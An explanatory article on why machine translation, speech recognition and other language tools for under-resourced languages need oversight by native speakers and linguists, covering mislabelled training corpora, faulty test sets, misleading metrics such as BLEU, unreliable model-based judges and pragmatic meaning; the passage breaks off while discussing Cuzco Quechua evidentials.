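# Why language technology for under-resourced languages needs oversight by native speakers and linguists

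## What is an under-resourced language, and who builds technology for it?

Language technology is software that handles human language, such as machine translation, speech recognition, spelling checkers and chatbots. Developers build most of it by training programs on text or recordings in a language. English, Mandarin and Spanish have enormous amounts of such data. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have little digital text, few transcribed recordings and little software, and researchers call them under-resourced, or low-resource.

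For a long time that shortage kept these languages out of mainstream products. Developers now release systems for hundreds of languages at once, sometimes more than a thousand, and no team speaks more than a fraction of them. Engineers, linguists and the language communities now disagree about who should examine the results and how much authority those reviewers should have.

### One label for very different languages

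The usual definition counts the data available for building a particular tool, so a language's class depends on the tool. In machine translation, the common unit is the parallel document, a text (mostly a single sentence) paired with its translation. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system from Meta that accepts 1,600 languages. It classes a language as high-resource above 50 million pairs, mid-resource above one million, low-resource down to 40,000, extremely low-resource down to 1,000, and zero-resource below that. Two of these thresholds are based on measured changes in translation quality, at about a million pairs and at about 40,000, which is roughly the size of a Bible translation plus one other source. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, instead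 counts hours of transcribed recordings and defines "low" as under ten.

A count of data also leaves out nearly everything about the speakers. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024) read 150 research papers that use the term "low-resource" and found no shared meaning. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data, at about 40 per cent. Others included a shortage of speakers or linguists, absence from schools and government, and unsettled spelling. Languages in the same data class can differ in almost every other way. Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers, yet it has more digital support than Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, which has about 50,000.

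Steven Bird, a linguist and computer scientist at Charles Darwin University in Australia, prefers to sort languages by what people do with them. *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (Bird, 2022) distinguishes standardised, local and contact languages. Standardised languages have a fixed spelling, schooling and mass media. Bird includes Irish and Zulu here because their speakers want the usual technologies, and institutions are working to supply the data. Local languages are small and mainly oral, and people use them with family and neighbours, often in one particular place. People use contact languages for trade, schooling and dealings with outsiders, and many of these are regional varieties of a standardised language, such as Aboriginal English. One person may use a local and a contact language on the same day. Bird cites the researcher Roland Kuhn, who called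 it ridiculous to use one term both for Tamil, with 75 million speakers and a written tradition thousands of years old, and for Cree, with 75,000 speakers and few written texts.

In *Centering the Speech Community*, Bird and Yibarbuk (2024) counted the languages on each side, using a standard catalogue of the world's languages. (Dean Yibarbuk is a senior elder in West Arnhem Land, in northern Australia.) Each group in their count contains several subgroups, so the median number of speakers is a range.

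| Group | Languages | Median speakers, by subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional: standard spelling, widespread literacy | 490 | 277,000 to 263 million |
| Oral, and children still learn it | 5,241 | 2,800 to 34,100 |
| Oral, and children no longer learn it | 1,437 | 12 to 1,500, apart from 330 dormant languages |

In *Must NLP be Extractive?*, Bird gives round figures of 500 institutional languages and 6,500 oral vernaculars. NLP, or natural language processing, is the research field behind language technology. Bird concludes that speech recognition and machine translation suit contact languages, which people already use for outside business, and that oral vernaculars need something different.

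The round numbers make the division look cleaner than it is. Keren and colleagues counted only languages with an established writing system, meaning one in frequent use that speakers can understand, and still found three times as many as Bird's total for institutional languages. Both counts can be right, because a language may have a working writing system that few of its speakers read easily. This matters for oversight because far fewer speakers of such a language can judge a transcript than can judge the recording.

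### How developers make a system

Developers begin by choosing a task, the languages to cover and the intended users. Keren and colleagues chose languages largely by technical tests. A language had to be spoken, not signed, and have an established script, and they gave lower priority to languages that earlier systems already covered. At this stage, speakers could say whether anybody wants the tool and what for. In the Aboriginal community where Bird and Yibarbuk worked, people liked to talk about words and their meanings, but nobody asked for machine translation.

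The next step is to build a corpus, a collection of text or recordings for training and testing. Meta used existing collections and also commissioned new ones, aiming for ten hours of speech from ten native speakers in each of 350 to 400 languages. Local organisations recruited and paid the speakers, who chose from more than 1,500 prompts and could stray from them. One speaker began by imagining life as a bird and ended by describing the nesting habits of local species. Transcription was harder because some speakers did not write their language comfortably or had no device that supported its script. In those cases, typists did the work, or somebody digitised handwritten notes elsewhere. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that each step away from the original speaker made accuracy harder to achieve.

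In this case, linguists looked at a few files in every commissioned language, and trained technicians inspected 279 languages in depth. For 206 languages, proficient speakers then judged whether a small sample, at most five recordings and ten transcripts, was an acceptable form of their language. They found wrong language labels in 20 of these languages. The team warns against generalising from such small samples to whole datasets, but a few files were enough to catch an error that would have put one language's speech into training under another's name.

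Translation systems rely on a narrower source, the Bible. It exists in more than 2,000 languages, and its numbered verses line up across all of them, so Alastruey and colleagues use it to train and test their system. They acknowledge that the Bible's language is often old and formal, and that a system that writes this way will sound unnatural. A speaker could point out wording that nobody would use today, and a linguist could identify the dialect and spelling convention each translation uses.

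Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the examples. One technical choice in this process determines how much a small language counts. Keren and colleagues draw examples from each language within a collection in proportion to (n/N)^β, where n is the amount of transcribed speech in that language, N is the total, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If one language has 1,000 hours and another has one, the larger supplies 1,000 times as many examples at β = 1, about 5.6 times as many at β = 0.25, and the same number at β = 0. Drawing equally from each language gave the lowest error rates for the smallest languages but worse results on collections with noisier recordings and more varied speakers, and the team settled on a compromise. Speakers know better than engineers which recordings most resemble everyday use.

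Developers then score the result, usually with an automatic metric, which compares the output with a reference answer without a human judge. For speech recognition, Meta uses the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the number of characters in the correct transcript. Its largest model made at most one error per ten characters in 78 per cent of the 1,570 languages in one test. Among 546 languages with under ten hours of training data, 195 met that standard. The standard is loose, because where words average five letters, it allows a mistake in about every second word. People judge the output far more rarely. For translation, Alastruey and colleagues gathered human ratings in 161 language directions (one language into another), a small share of the directions their system attempts.

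Release is the last stage, and the last practical point at which speakers could stop a system. Meta published the speech models and the commissioned recordings for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. But open release also lets speakers of a missing language add it themselves, with mediocre results, without waiting for Meta to choose it. Keren and colleagues built a version that transcribes a language absent from its training after seeing a few recordings with their transcripts. With ten such examples, its error rate on 32 held-out languages was 14.4 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent for the best model without examples.

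### Who builds, and how far coverage reaches

Large companies have the widest reach. *Beyond English-Centric AI* (Radiya-Dixit and Bogen, 2024), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organisation, describes their usual approach as "one model, all languages". Its examples are Meta's No Language Left Behind, which covers 200 languages, and Google's 1,000 Languages Initiative. The report contrasts these with eight regional research groups. AI4Bharat, a university laboratory in India, recorded conversations in 22 Indian languages. It first tested its scenarios in a rural district, and changed "hailing a cab" to arranging transport for cattle or food grains. Masakhane, a grassroots community of researchers and speakers working on African languages, is open to people without formal training in the field.

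Regional companies also build language technology, and the categories of builder overlap. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025), who work at Sunbird AI in Uganda, argue in *Sunflower* that the leading models serve the languages with the most speakers first and support the rest unevenly, and that concentrating on one region is more efficient. Their models cover most Ugandan languages but are built on Qwen 3, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Meta funded community recording projects and used their data in its speech recogniser.

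Estimates of how many African languages have any tool differ by a factor of about twelve. Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, found that the models they reviewed support 42 languages, which leaves over 98 per cent without support. Their review predates Meta's latest systems. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, gives a total of 2,144 languages, of which at least 150 have speech recognition, 64 appear in a major benchmark (a standard test) and 20 have a regional language model. The figure of 150 is a very cautious minimum, since Keren and colleagues tested 389 languages from the Atlantic-Congo group alone, nearly all of them African, and 280 met the one-in-ten standard. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) gives the highest figure, listing two research models that support about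 517 languages. Coverage therefore ranges from 2 to 24 per cent, depending on what counts as a tool, and speakers may not find the tools usable even where a language is counted as supported.

Text is even scarcer. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 53 African languages among 341 active Wikipedias and puts the African share of FineWeb-2, a large multilingual web corpus, at under half a per cent.

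### Consulting, checking and deciding

Almost every builder now reports some involvement of speakers, so the kind of involvement matters more than whether there is any. Developers who consult speakers ask for their views but remain free to ignore them. Speakers who check a system examine its data or output, and their influence is limited to the errors they find. Speakers who decide have authority over the system's purpose, data and release, including the authority to say no.

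Masakhane's participants come close to deciding how the technology is built. A person who joins as a translator may later guide the building of models, and participants vote on agendas. In a smaller case, from a paper that Nigatu and colleagues read, researchers had 24 hours of recordings in Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language. Community members told them that it would be inappropriate to use the voices of speakers who had died, and the team kept 3.46 hours. A check for errors would not have excluded those voices, because the objection was not about the quality of the recordings.

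Full native-speaker oversight means that fluent speakers review a system's data, outputs and purpose, and have the power to change or stop it. A native speaker grew up using the language; where few remain, fluent second-language speakers may have to do the work. Linguistic oversight is narrower and means that people trained in analysing language check a system's grammar, spelling, dialects and conventions of use. A tool is top-down if outsiders decided its purpose, data and release without the speech community, the people who use the language with one another and share norms for using it. Marivate describes much of the field's work between 2014 and 2018 as top-down, when researchers rarely had any lived experience of the languages they modelled. Radiya-Dixit and Bogen apply the term to projects that consult communities but form no lasting partnership with them.

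By these definitions, a project can employ hundreds of speakers and remain largely top-down. Meta's speech recogniser is hard to classify because speakers were paid, shaped what they talked about and corrected its language labels, while the company kept the main decisions about scoring and release. Keren and colleagues offer a serious defence for going ahead, arguing that leaving a language out is also a decision, which leaves oral archives as raw audio and nudges younger speakers towards languages that have the tools. This is a good reason for somebody to build the technology, but it does not settle who should make the decisions about it.

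Arguments for oversight often combine two separate claims. The first is that speakers must check a system before people rely on it. This depends on evidence about how often errors occur, who can see them, and what damage they do. The second is that speakers may refuse a system, however accurate it is. This depends on who has authority over a language, and it draws on data sovereignty, the claim that a people has the right to govern data about itself. An engineer could accept the first claim and hire reviewers for every language, but still hold that anyone may build a translator for any of them. A community could also welcome or even request a tool and get one full of mistakes.

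## Why can't developers see the errors themselves?

Developers who cannot read a language still have to decide whether their system works in it. Without a reader, they rely on the language label on the training text, a score on a test set and, increasingly, another language model's evaluation. Each of these can be wrong without the developers noticing. They also tend to fail for the same languages, because they all depend on text and human ratings that under-resourced languages lack.

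### Training text that nobody reads

Programs gather most of the training text for small languages. A crawler downloads web pages, a language identifier guesses the language of each, and for translation another program pairs sentences that seem to mean the same thing. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked the results with 51 volunteers who together knew about 70 languages well. The volunteers reviewed 100 random lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five public datasets, marking each line as correct, mistranslated, in the wrong language or not language at all. They found no correct lines in 15 collections, and in 87 fewer than half the sampled lines were usable.

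Much of the text labelled Shona in a dataset called mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. In another dataset, 48 collections carried the codes of sign languages but held ordinary written text, mostly English or Spanish. Mispaired translations were harder to spot than wrong labels because the two sentences often looked alike. For example, an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK was paired with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands.

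The usual way of averaging hid these errors. The mC4 sample was 93 per cent correct when each line counted equally, but 72 per cent correct when each language did. For another dataset, CCAligned, the figure dropped from 54 to 29 per cent. More than 63 per cent of the lines in mC4 come from eight large languages with nearly perfect text, so a developer who samples the whole dataset will mostly see those. Developers had also tuned and tested their collection methods mainly on larger languages.

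The audit complicates the case for native speakers, because volunteers also labelled languages they did not know, using dictionaries and web searches. On a subset of CCAligned, they agreed with proficient speakers 79 per cent of the time on whether a line was correct. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that anybody can find the worst problems by scanning 100 lines. Many developers, then, could have seen these errors but did not look. However, agreement fell to 66 per cent when the labels were finer, and the scheme had no label for text that is in the right language but unnatural, which an outsider with a dictionary is poorly placed to notice.

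Automatic filtering did not solve the problem either. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran a stronger language identifier over the noisiest CCAligned collections, the median share of correct lines rose from 13.8 to 43.9 per cent, but the filter also removed most of the good lines. The Lingala collection went from 8 to 80 per cent correct but shrank from 22,000 lines to 3,000, probably too few to build anything with.

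Five years later, a similar audit of Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland, gave results at least as bad. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) used the same labels, and a native speaker of an eastern variety did the marking. NLLB, a web-mined parallel corpus that shares its name with Meta's No Language Left Behind, contains more than 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs, but 99 of the 100 sampled were unusable. HPLT 3.0, a recent web corpus, has 1.6 million lines labelled Lombard, but 12 per cent of the sample was correct. Much of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. In a third corpus, 93 per cent of the sample was boilerplate, almost all of it stubs about towns and stations that bots had written for Wikipedia.

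An outsider would probably recognise the bot-written stubs after reading a dozen of them. It is much harder to tell Lombard from Piedmontese, or to notice that nearly all the genuine text follows western spelling and that eastern varieties are almost absent. Even the native speaker could not always tell which of the competing spelling systems a sentence used.

Automated collection can work when the source is well documented. *WorldSpeech* (2026) gathers recordings from places such as parliaments and broadcasters, which state the language themselves. An automatic identifier run on the transcripts confirmed the label for 98.5 per cent of the hours. The largest mismatch the paper singles out, 18 per cent English in the Afrikaans set, came from speakers in the South African Parliament who switch languages. These results are reassuring, but the identifier is the same kind of tool that mislabels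 web text. For the Slovak part of FineWeb-2, *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) proposes that an AI agent write tests to run on the corpus without labelling any text itself. The knowledge behind the tests has to come from people who know Slovak.

### Tests with wrong answers in them

Even with a clean corpus, developers need a test set, a collection of sentences with trusted translations. The standard one for small languages is FLORES, now maintained as FLORES+. Professional translators put about 3,000 English sentences from Wikimedia's news, children's book and travel sites into more than 200 languages. The stated pass mark for quality was 90 out of 100.

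Native speakers have since rechecked parts of the FLORES dataset. Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, had volunteers review and correct the two public portions, which contain 997 and 1,012 sentences. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, asked one native speaker of each of four other languages to judge the first 50 sentences.

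| Language | Sentences in the set reviewed | Sentences with at least one error | Share | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinghpaw (Myanmar) | 50 | 49 | 98% | Taguchi and colleagues |
| South Azerbaijani | 50 | 38 | 76% | Taguchi and colleagues |
| Asante Twi | 50 | 23 | 46% | Taguchi and colleagues |
| Hausa | 2,009 | 702 | 35% | Abdulmumin and colleagues |
| Japanese | 50 | 16 | 32% | Taguchi and colleagues |
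| isiZulu | 2,009 | 416 | 21% | Abdulmumin and colleagues |
| Xitsonga | 1,012 | 83 | 8% | Abdulmumin and colleagues |
| Northern Sotho | 2,009 | 129 | 6% | Abdulmumin and colleagues |

The two studies used different reviewers and instructions, so the rows are only roughly comparable, and a single strict reviewer can raise a figure. The individual mistakes are less open to argument. The Hausa translation turned the organisation Planned Parenthood into a phrase meaning "planned parents". A Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean birth made Nadia both the baby and the patient. An English sentence reported that police had asked protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic was building up, but in the Jinghpaw translation, people were told to organise the houses that blocked the way.

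Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that a significant part of the Hausa text was machine output, because several of its wrong word choices matched Google Translate's. If they are right, developers have been scoring some systems partly by how closely their output matches another system's mistakes.

The quality of FLORES+ varies by language. In the Lombard audit, every sampled FLORES+ translation was correct, although about 60 per cent of the text used western spelling and only 11 to 17 per cent used eastern.

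Taguchi and colleagues tested how a flawed test set affects a developer's choices. They took a translation model from Meta's No Language Left Behind and trained it further on Jinghpaw folktales, histories and dictionary examples. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The extra training lowered the model's Jinghpaw-to-English score on FLORES+ from 13.95 to 5.41, but raised its score on unseen stories from 2.29 to 12.95 and on everyday dialogues from 16.66 to 23.49. A developer relying on FLORES+ would have rejected the model that was better at dialogue. Part of the drop on FLORES+ must come from subject matter, since folktales are poor preparation for news about motor racing, but with 49 of 50 reference sentences faulty, nobody can say how much.

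Corrections also spread slowly. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset for testing translation metrics, builds on FLORES+ and calls it high-quality without mentioning the languages where speakers found otherwise. That description may be fair for the nine languages *XQ-MEval* uses.

Newer test sets often repeat the method that caused the trouble, translation from English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Counting each language in each dataset once, 56 per cent of the material was translated from English. Only eight of the 51 benchmarks include information on who the annotators were. The review gives the share of languages that appear in just one dataset as 36 per cent, but the count printed with it, 48 of 219, is 22 per cent. On either figure,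 dozens of languages have only one test and nothing to compare it against. The languages with the most resources are typically tested on 14 kinds of task, while the 160 with the fewest are tested on one to three and have almost no safety tests.

A speaker's review nearly always changes a translation, though how much depends on the translation. For *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026), language experts reviewed 200 translated test questions per language and had to edit 72 per cent of them. The share ranged from 43 per cent for Turkish to 86 per cent for Chinese, so even languages with plenty of data have this problem. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a test of customer-service agents to Southeast Asian languages, records 2,894 approved corrections after native-speaker review. By contrast, the people who checked *μ²-Bench* (2026) did not speak the target languages.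 They used Google Translate to turn the translations back into English and read the result. The paper acknowledges that awkward or unnatural wording may have survived.

### When the dangerous answer scores higher

Suppose the corpus is clean and the test set correct. The developer still has to turn thousands of outputs into a number, and the traditional way is to count the words that an output shares with the reference translation. BLEU, the best-known metric of this type, works as follows:

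BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and wₙ is the weight given to each sequence length. The brevity penalty, BP, is e^(1 − r/c) when the output has fewer words (c) than the reference (r), and 1 otherwise. With only one- and two-word sequences, equally weighted, the formula reduces to BP × √(p₁ × p₂).

For example, the reference might be "Do not drink the water", output A "Do drink the water" and output B "The water is unsafe", with capital letters ignored.

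| | A: "Do drink the water" | B: "The water is unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 4 of 4 (do, drink, the, water) | 2 of 4 (the, water) |
| Two-word sequences found in the reference | 2 of 3 (drink the, the water) | 1 of 3 (the water) |
| √(p₁ × p₂) | √(1 × 0.667) = 0.816 | √(0.5 × 0.333) = 0.408 |
| Brevity penalty, 4 words against 5 | e^(−0.25) = 0.779 | e^(−0.25) = 0.779 |
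| Score | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Output A could poison somebody, yet it scores twice as high as output B, which would keep them safe. Standard BLEU, which counts sequences of up to four words and replaces any zero with a small value, gives them about 0.50 and 0.25, so the order does not change. The metric treats "not" as one word among five. An English speaker sees the problem at once, but a developer who doesn't read Jinghpaw would have only the scores to judge the same two outputs in that language.

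In practice, BLEU pools the counts over a whole test set, so one unusual sentence has little effect on the total. For the same reason, a system that regularly drops negatives can lose very little. Taguchi and colleagues found that even fake translations they built from only the names in the English sentence and a string of filler words scored above zero in every language they tried.

Metrics that compare whole words also score languages differently depending on how they form words. "I know them" is three words in Hausa (*Na san su*) and one in isiZulu (*Ngiyabazi*). If one of the Hausa words is wrong, the output still gets credit for the other two, but an error in any part of the isiZulu word loses all the credit. In languages without settled spelling, these metrics also count a correct word as wrong if it is spelled differently from the reference. Metrics that compare characters instead,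 such as chrF, reduce both problems.

Newer metrics are themselves trained models. COMET, for example, is trained on human ratings of translations to predict the rating a person would give. It recognises good paraphrases better than BLEU does, as long as its training has prepared it for the language. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) points out that COMET usually relies on an underlying model covering 100 languages, which include Hausa but not Fongbe, a language of Benin. In that paper's tests, such neural metrics failed for both languages, even though the underlying model covers Hausa. Agreement between automatic metrics and human judgement also varied greatly by language, with a rank correlation of 1.0 for Fongbe and 0.5 for Hausa.

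Automatic metrics can work better for other languages. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) compared metrics with human rankings and found BLEU close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto. COMET and a similar metric did much better, even without fine-tuning on Esperanto. But Esperanto takes most of its vocabulary from European languages, and COMET was trained largely on ratings of translations in European languages. According to *AfriScience-MT* (2026), it underperforms on African ones. That paper instead uses SSA-COMET, which was trained on human ratings for 14 African language pairs. So the metric improved once speakers of African languages had supplied ratings, and the same improvement isn't available for languages without such ratings.

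Even a good metric can miss most errors when used as a filter. *IndicDBBench* (2026), which tests database queries in Indian languages, used a version of COMET that needs no reference translation to flag translations scoring below a threshold. Native speakers then judged all the flagged translations and 200 unflagged ones per language, without knowing which were which. In Hindi, 38 per cent of the flagged translations had changed the meaning, compared with 4 per cent of the unflagged sample. But far more translations were unflagged, so in every language except Marathi, an estimated 76 to 89 per cent of the errors had passed the threshold.

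### Models that grade other models

BLEU and COMET suit translation, where there is a correct answer. A chatbot's advice or story has no single reference to compare it with, so somebody has to read it. Models now produce such text in more languages than anybody has organised readers for. In May 2026, Marivate named this the Annotation Scarcity Paradox, defined as a structural friction that arises when the technical capacity to produce and scale models outpaces the human capacity to evaluate them. That human capacity includes annotators and linguists, as well as communities' participation and their say over whose knowledge counts.

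Until about 2018, small teams built small tools and could judge them well enough from a rough automatic score. From 2019, models covering a hundred languages appeared, along with leaderboards that rewarded high scores on shared tests. Since 2023, models have written open-ended text, and judging its fluency, accuracy, safety and cultural fit takes much more than the ability to read the language. Each item therefore takes more work to check, and the number of languages has grown at the same time.

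Marivate's paper is a narrative review that does not measure the gap, and Marivate acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from Africa. Some of the studies above support it with evidence from elsewhere. Taguchi and colleagues used one annotator per language because they could not find any other qualified annotators, and the Lombard audit also relied on a single speaker. But Kreutzer and colleagues found volunteers for about 70 languages within their research field. The shortage seems partly due to developers rarely asking speakers for help or paying them, which is close to Marivate's complaint that speakers' involvement is underpaid and shallow.

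Many developers respond by having a language model grade the output. This judge receives the task, the output and a set of criteria, and returns a score or a preference. The method is cheap and often works well in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used such judges in multilingual or low-resource work. Eight never compared the judge with human or other trusted labels, and three of those eight covered under-resourced languages. In another paper, researchers built a judge for dialogue in five languages but checked it against people only in English, where it was least likely to fail. The survey also cites Fu and Liu, who measured how consistent judges were across 25 languages. The average Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was about 0.3, and larger models did not directly improve it.

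Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had people and a model mark passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. The model marked largely the same passages across three runs, with an overlap (F1, where 1 is identical) of 0.82 for Hausa. Its overlap with the human annotations was only 0.08 for Hausa and 0.07 for Xhosa when passages had to match exactly, and 0.20 and 0.17 when partial matches counted. The human annotators also agreed with one another much less than the model's runs did, so some of this gap reflects differences in how people do the task. Still, a developer who got the same answer from the model three times would have learned almost nothing about what Hausa speakers thought.

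How well automated judges agree with human ones depends heavily on what they have to assess. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions on topics such as kinship, burial and proverbs, and a native speaker scored the models' open-ended answers. Automated judges agreed with the human scores on the quality of the language but failed to assess whether the cultural content was true. One possible reason is that some models do much worse in Igbo than in English. Meta's Llama 3.3 got 99 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right in English and 46 per cent in Igbo, though Gemini 2.0 Flash lost only about one point.

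Language models used as judges can err in either direction, which makes their errors harder to correct. The survey of 33 papers cites a study in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores where human opinions differed, most strongly in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), the newer GPT-5.2 graded language lessons in ten African languages and mostly gave lower marks than native speakers did. The gap was larger for Yoruba and Zulu than for most of the others.

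There is good evidence that stronger models have helped. *WAXAL* (2026), an African speech corpus, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade whether a speech system's output kept the meaning of a reference text. Native speakers scored 99 of the same items, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.74 for Akan and 0.68 for Amharic. On average, the model scored items only 0.03 higher than the speakers did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The task was relatively easy because the model was given the correct text. Even so, a correlation of about 0.7 means the model's scores account for roughly half of the variation in the speakers' scores. The scores are therefore useful for ranking systems but much less useful for deciding whether a particular sentence is safe to publish.

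Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, found a similar mixture when they tested 53 models in 30 languages for the translation company RWS. Translation into languages with little web text was still clearly worse, but the gap was narrowing with successive releases. To avoid needing a judge who knows Kinyarwanda or Dzongkha, they had each model translate an English text into the other language and back, and a panel of models compared the two English versions. They validated the panel against professional annotators. They also discuss a known weakness of the method, which is that a good translation back into English does not prove that the first translation was good. For example, a model could leave an English word untranslated and reproduce it perfectly in the final English version.

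The same benchmark also asked models to spot ungrammatical sentences. The best score was 0.36, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Linguists had deliberately chosen the hardest items, so models would do better on ordinary text. More importantly, the models tended to accept bad sentences and seldom rejected good ones, so a model used as a judge will pass a system that writes fluent but faulty text. Burkert and colleagues also left out languages without a settled written standard, which include a large share of under-resourced languages.

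A developer's instructions to the AI judge can narrow the test further. *Translate-R1* (2026) used the model Claude Opus to audit translated test questions in low-resource languages and reported 98.4 per cent fidelity. The model was told to check that each question was in the claimed language (partly by its script), that the answer had the right format and that the text related to the English original. A question could meet all these conditions and still confuse a speaker of the language.

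Newer models than these judges are already in use and may agree with speakers more closely, but developers need speakers of each language to find out. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that developers must validate both the choice of judge and how they prompt it separately for every language, and that its results are no reason to leave low-resource languages out. In *WAXAL*, the judge graded 19 languages, and native speakers checked its grading in two of them.

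## What can a correct translation still get wrong?

In Hindi, *dekhte hain, try karungi* is a common reply to an invitation. According to *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), native speakers recognise it as a polite refusal. The translation "Let's see, I'll try" gets every word right, but an English-speaking host who reads it will probably expect the guest to come.

The host lacks a piece of pragmatic knowledge. Pragmatics is the study of what people do and imply with words in context, beyond literal meaning. The translation would score lower on BLEU and similar metrics only if the reference translation conveyed the guest's intention instead of the literal words.

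### Speech acts

A sentence has a content and a use. Faller (2002), in *Semantics and Pragmatics of Evidentials in Cuzco Quechua*, gives a standard pair of examples. "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" have the same content, that the listener will leave, but the first is a prediction and the second is an order. Predictions, orders, promises and refusals are all speech acts, things people do by speaking.

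People often say one thing to mean another, such as asking a question to give an order. Singh and colleagues describe a Hindi-speaking mother who walks into her son's room at eleven in the morning and asks whether today is a holiday, meaning that he should get up. English-speaking parents do this too, so a model trained mainly on English may well interpret her correctly. It is more likely to fail when an expression's intended meaning depends on local custom. A Tamil host may tell departing guests *kai nenachu po*, "wet your hands and go", which is a warm invitation to stay and eat. Singh and colleagues gave five models a version of this remark. Three took it as an instruction to go home and eat, and two took it as advice about hygiene.

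The same kind of failure can turn praise into an insult. In Twi, *wo maame awo wo*, roughly "your mother has given birth to you", can express admiration. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, point out that a literal translation can make it sound insulting. They offer the phrase as an illustration and don't report that any particular product has failed on it, but the problem could arise in an ordinary system. A speech recogniser transcribes what somebody said, and a second program translates the transcript or works out what the speaker wants. Even if the recogniser got every word right, for a word error rate of zero, the person at the other end could still take offence. Cunningham and colleagues call this misalignment, to distinguish it from misrecognition, where the words themselves are wrong.

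### Implied meaning

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed an influential account of how listeners work out what people mean from what they say. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which Grice described in terms of four maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). In an example from Northern Virginia Community College's *Pragmatics*, a textbook chapter, someone asks whether Raj fed the cat and cleaned the litter box, and the reply is "He fed the cat." The listener concludes that Raj didn't clean the box, because a cooperative speaker would have said so if he had. Linguists call such an unspoken conclusion an implicature.

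What listeners conclude from a reply depends on how much they expect people to say. The linguistic anthropologist Elinor Ochs Keenan argued in *The universality of conversational postulates* (1976) that this expectation differs between communities, using evidence from speakers of Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar. In one example, a person asks where somebody's mother is and is told she is "either in the house or at the market". An English speaker would conclude that the person replying doesn't know which. Keenan reported that Malagasy listeners don't usually conclude this, because news is scarce and brings prestige to those who have it, so people are reluctant to give it away. A translator could put the reply into flawless English, and an assistant trained on English would then wrongly record that the speaker didn't know.

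Prince (1982), in *Grice and Universality*, replied that breaking a maxim is different from lacking it. English speakers break the maxim of quantity regularly, and listeners draw conclusions from it when they do. Prince's main example is another exchange from Keenan's paper. Someone asks how to open a door and learns that if one doesn't open it from the inside, it won't open. Strictly, this leaves open what happens to a person who does try from the inside, since the door might be sealed shut. Prince reconstructs how the listener gets further:

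1. The reply is logically equivalent to "one tries from the inside, or the door won't open".
2. Listeners ordinarily take "or" to mean one or the other and not both, which is itself an effect of the maxim of quantity.
3. Excluding "both" excludes the case where one tries from the inside and the door stays shut.
4. So, for all the speaker knows, trying from the inside will open it.

Malagasy listeners therefore seem to reason as English listeners do. Prince explains the answer about the mother the same way. The listener notices that the speaker is holding something back, and the speaker would gain no prestige if nobody noticed.

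Prince admits that this doesn't prove that Malagasy speakers have the maxim. The argument also relies on a guess about what the person at the door concluded, because Keenan didn't say. But it narrows the disagreement. Keenan also thought that Grice's analysis remained useful if researchers compared communities carefully. On either view, the listener has to know that people in this community often withhold news. Prince's view is more encouraging for developers, since a model's general ability to draw inferences would carry over and it would need only the local facts, which somebody who knows the community would still have to supply.

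### How the speaker knows

English speakers can say "It is raining" without revealing how they know. Cuzco Quechua, a language of southern Peru, has three endings, called evidentials, that give this information. Faller worked out their meanings with speakers in Cuzco.

| Cuzco Quechua | Content | What the ending adds |
|---|---|---|
| *para-sha-n-mi* | It is raining | The speaker sees it |
| *para-sha-n-si* | It is raining | Somebody told the speaker |
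| *para-sha-n-chá* | It might, or must, be raining | The speaker is guessing or reasoning |

*Para* means rain, *-sha* marks something in progress, and *-n* marks the third person, as "it" does in English. The evidential comes last.

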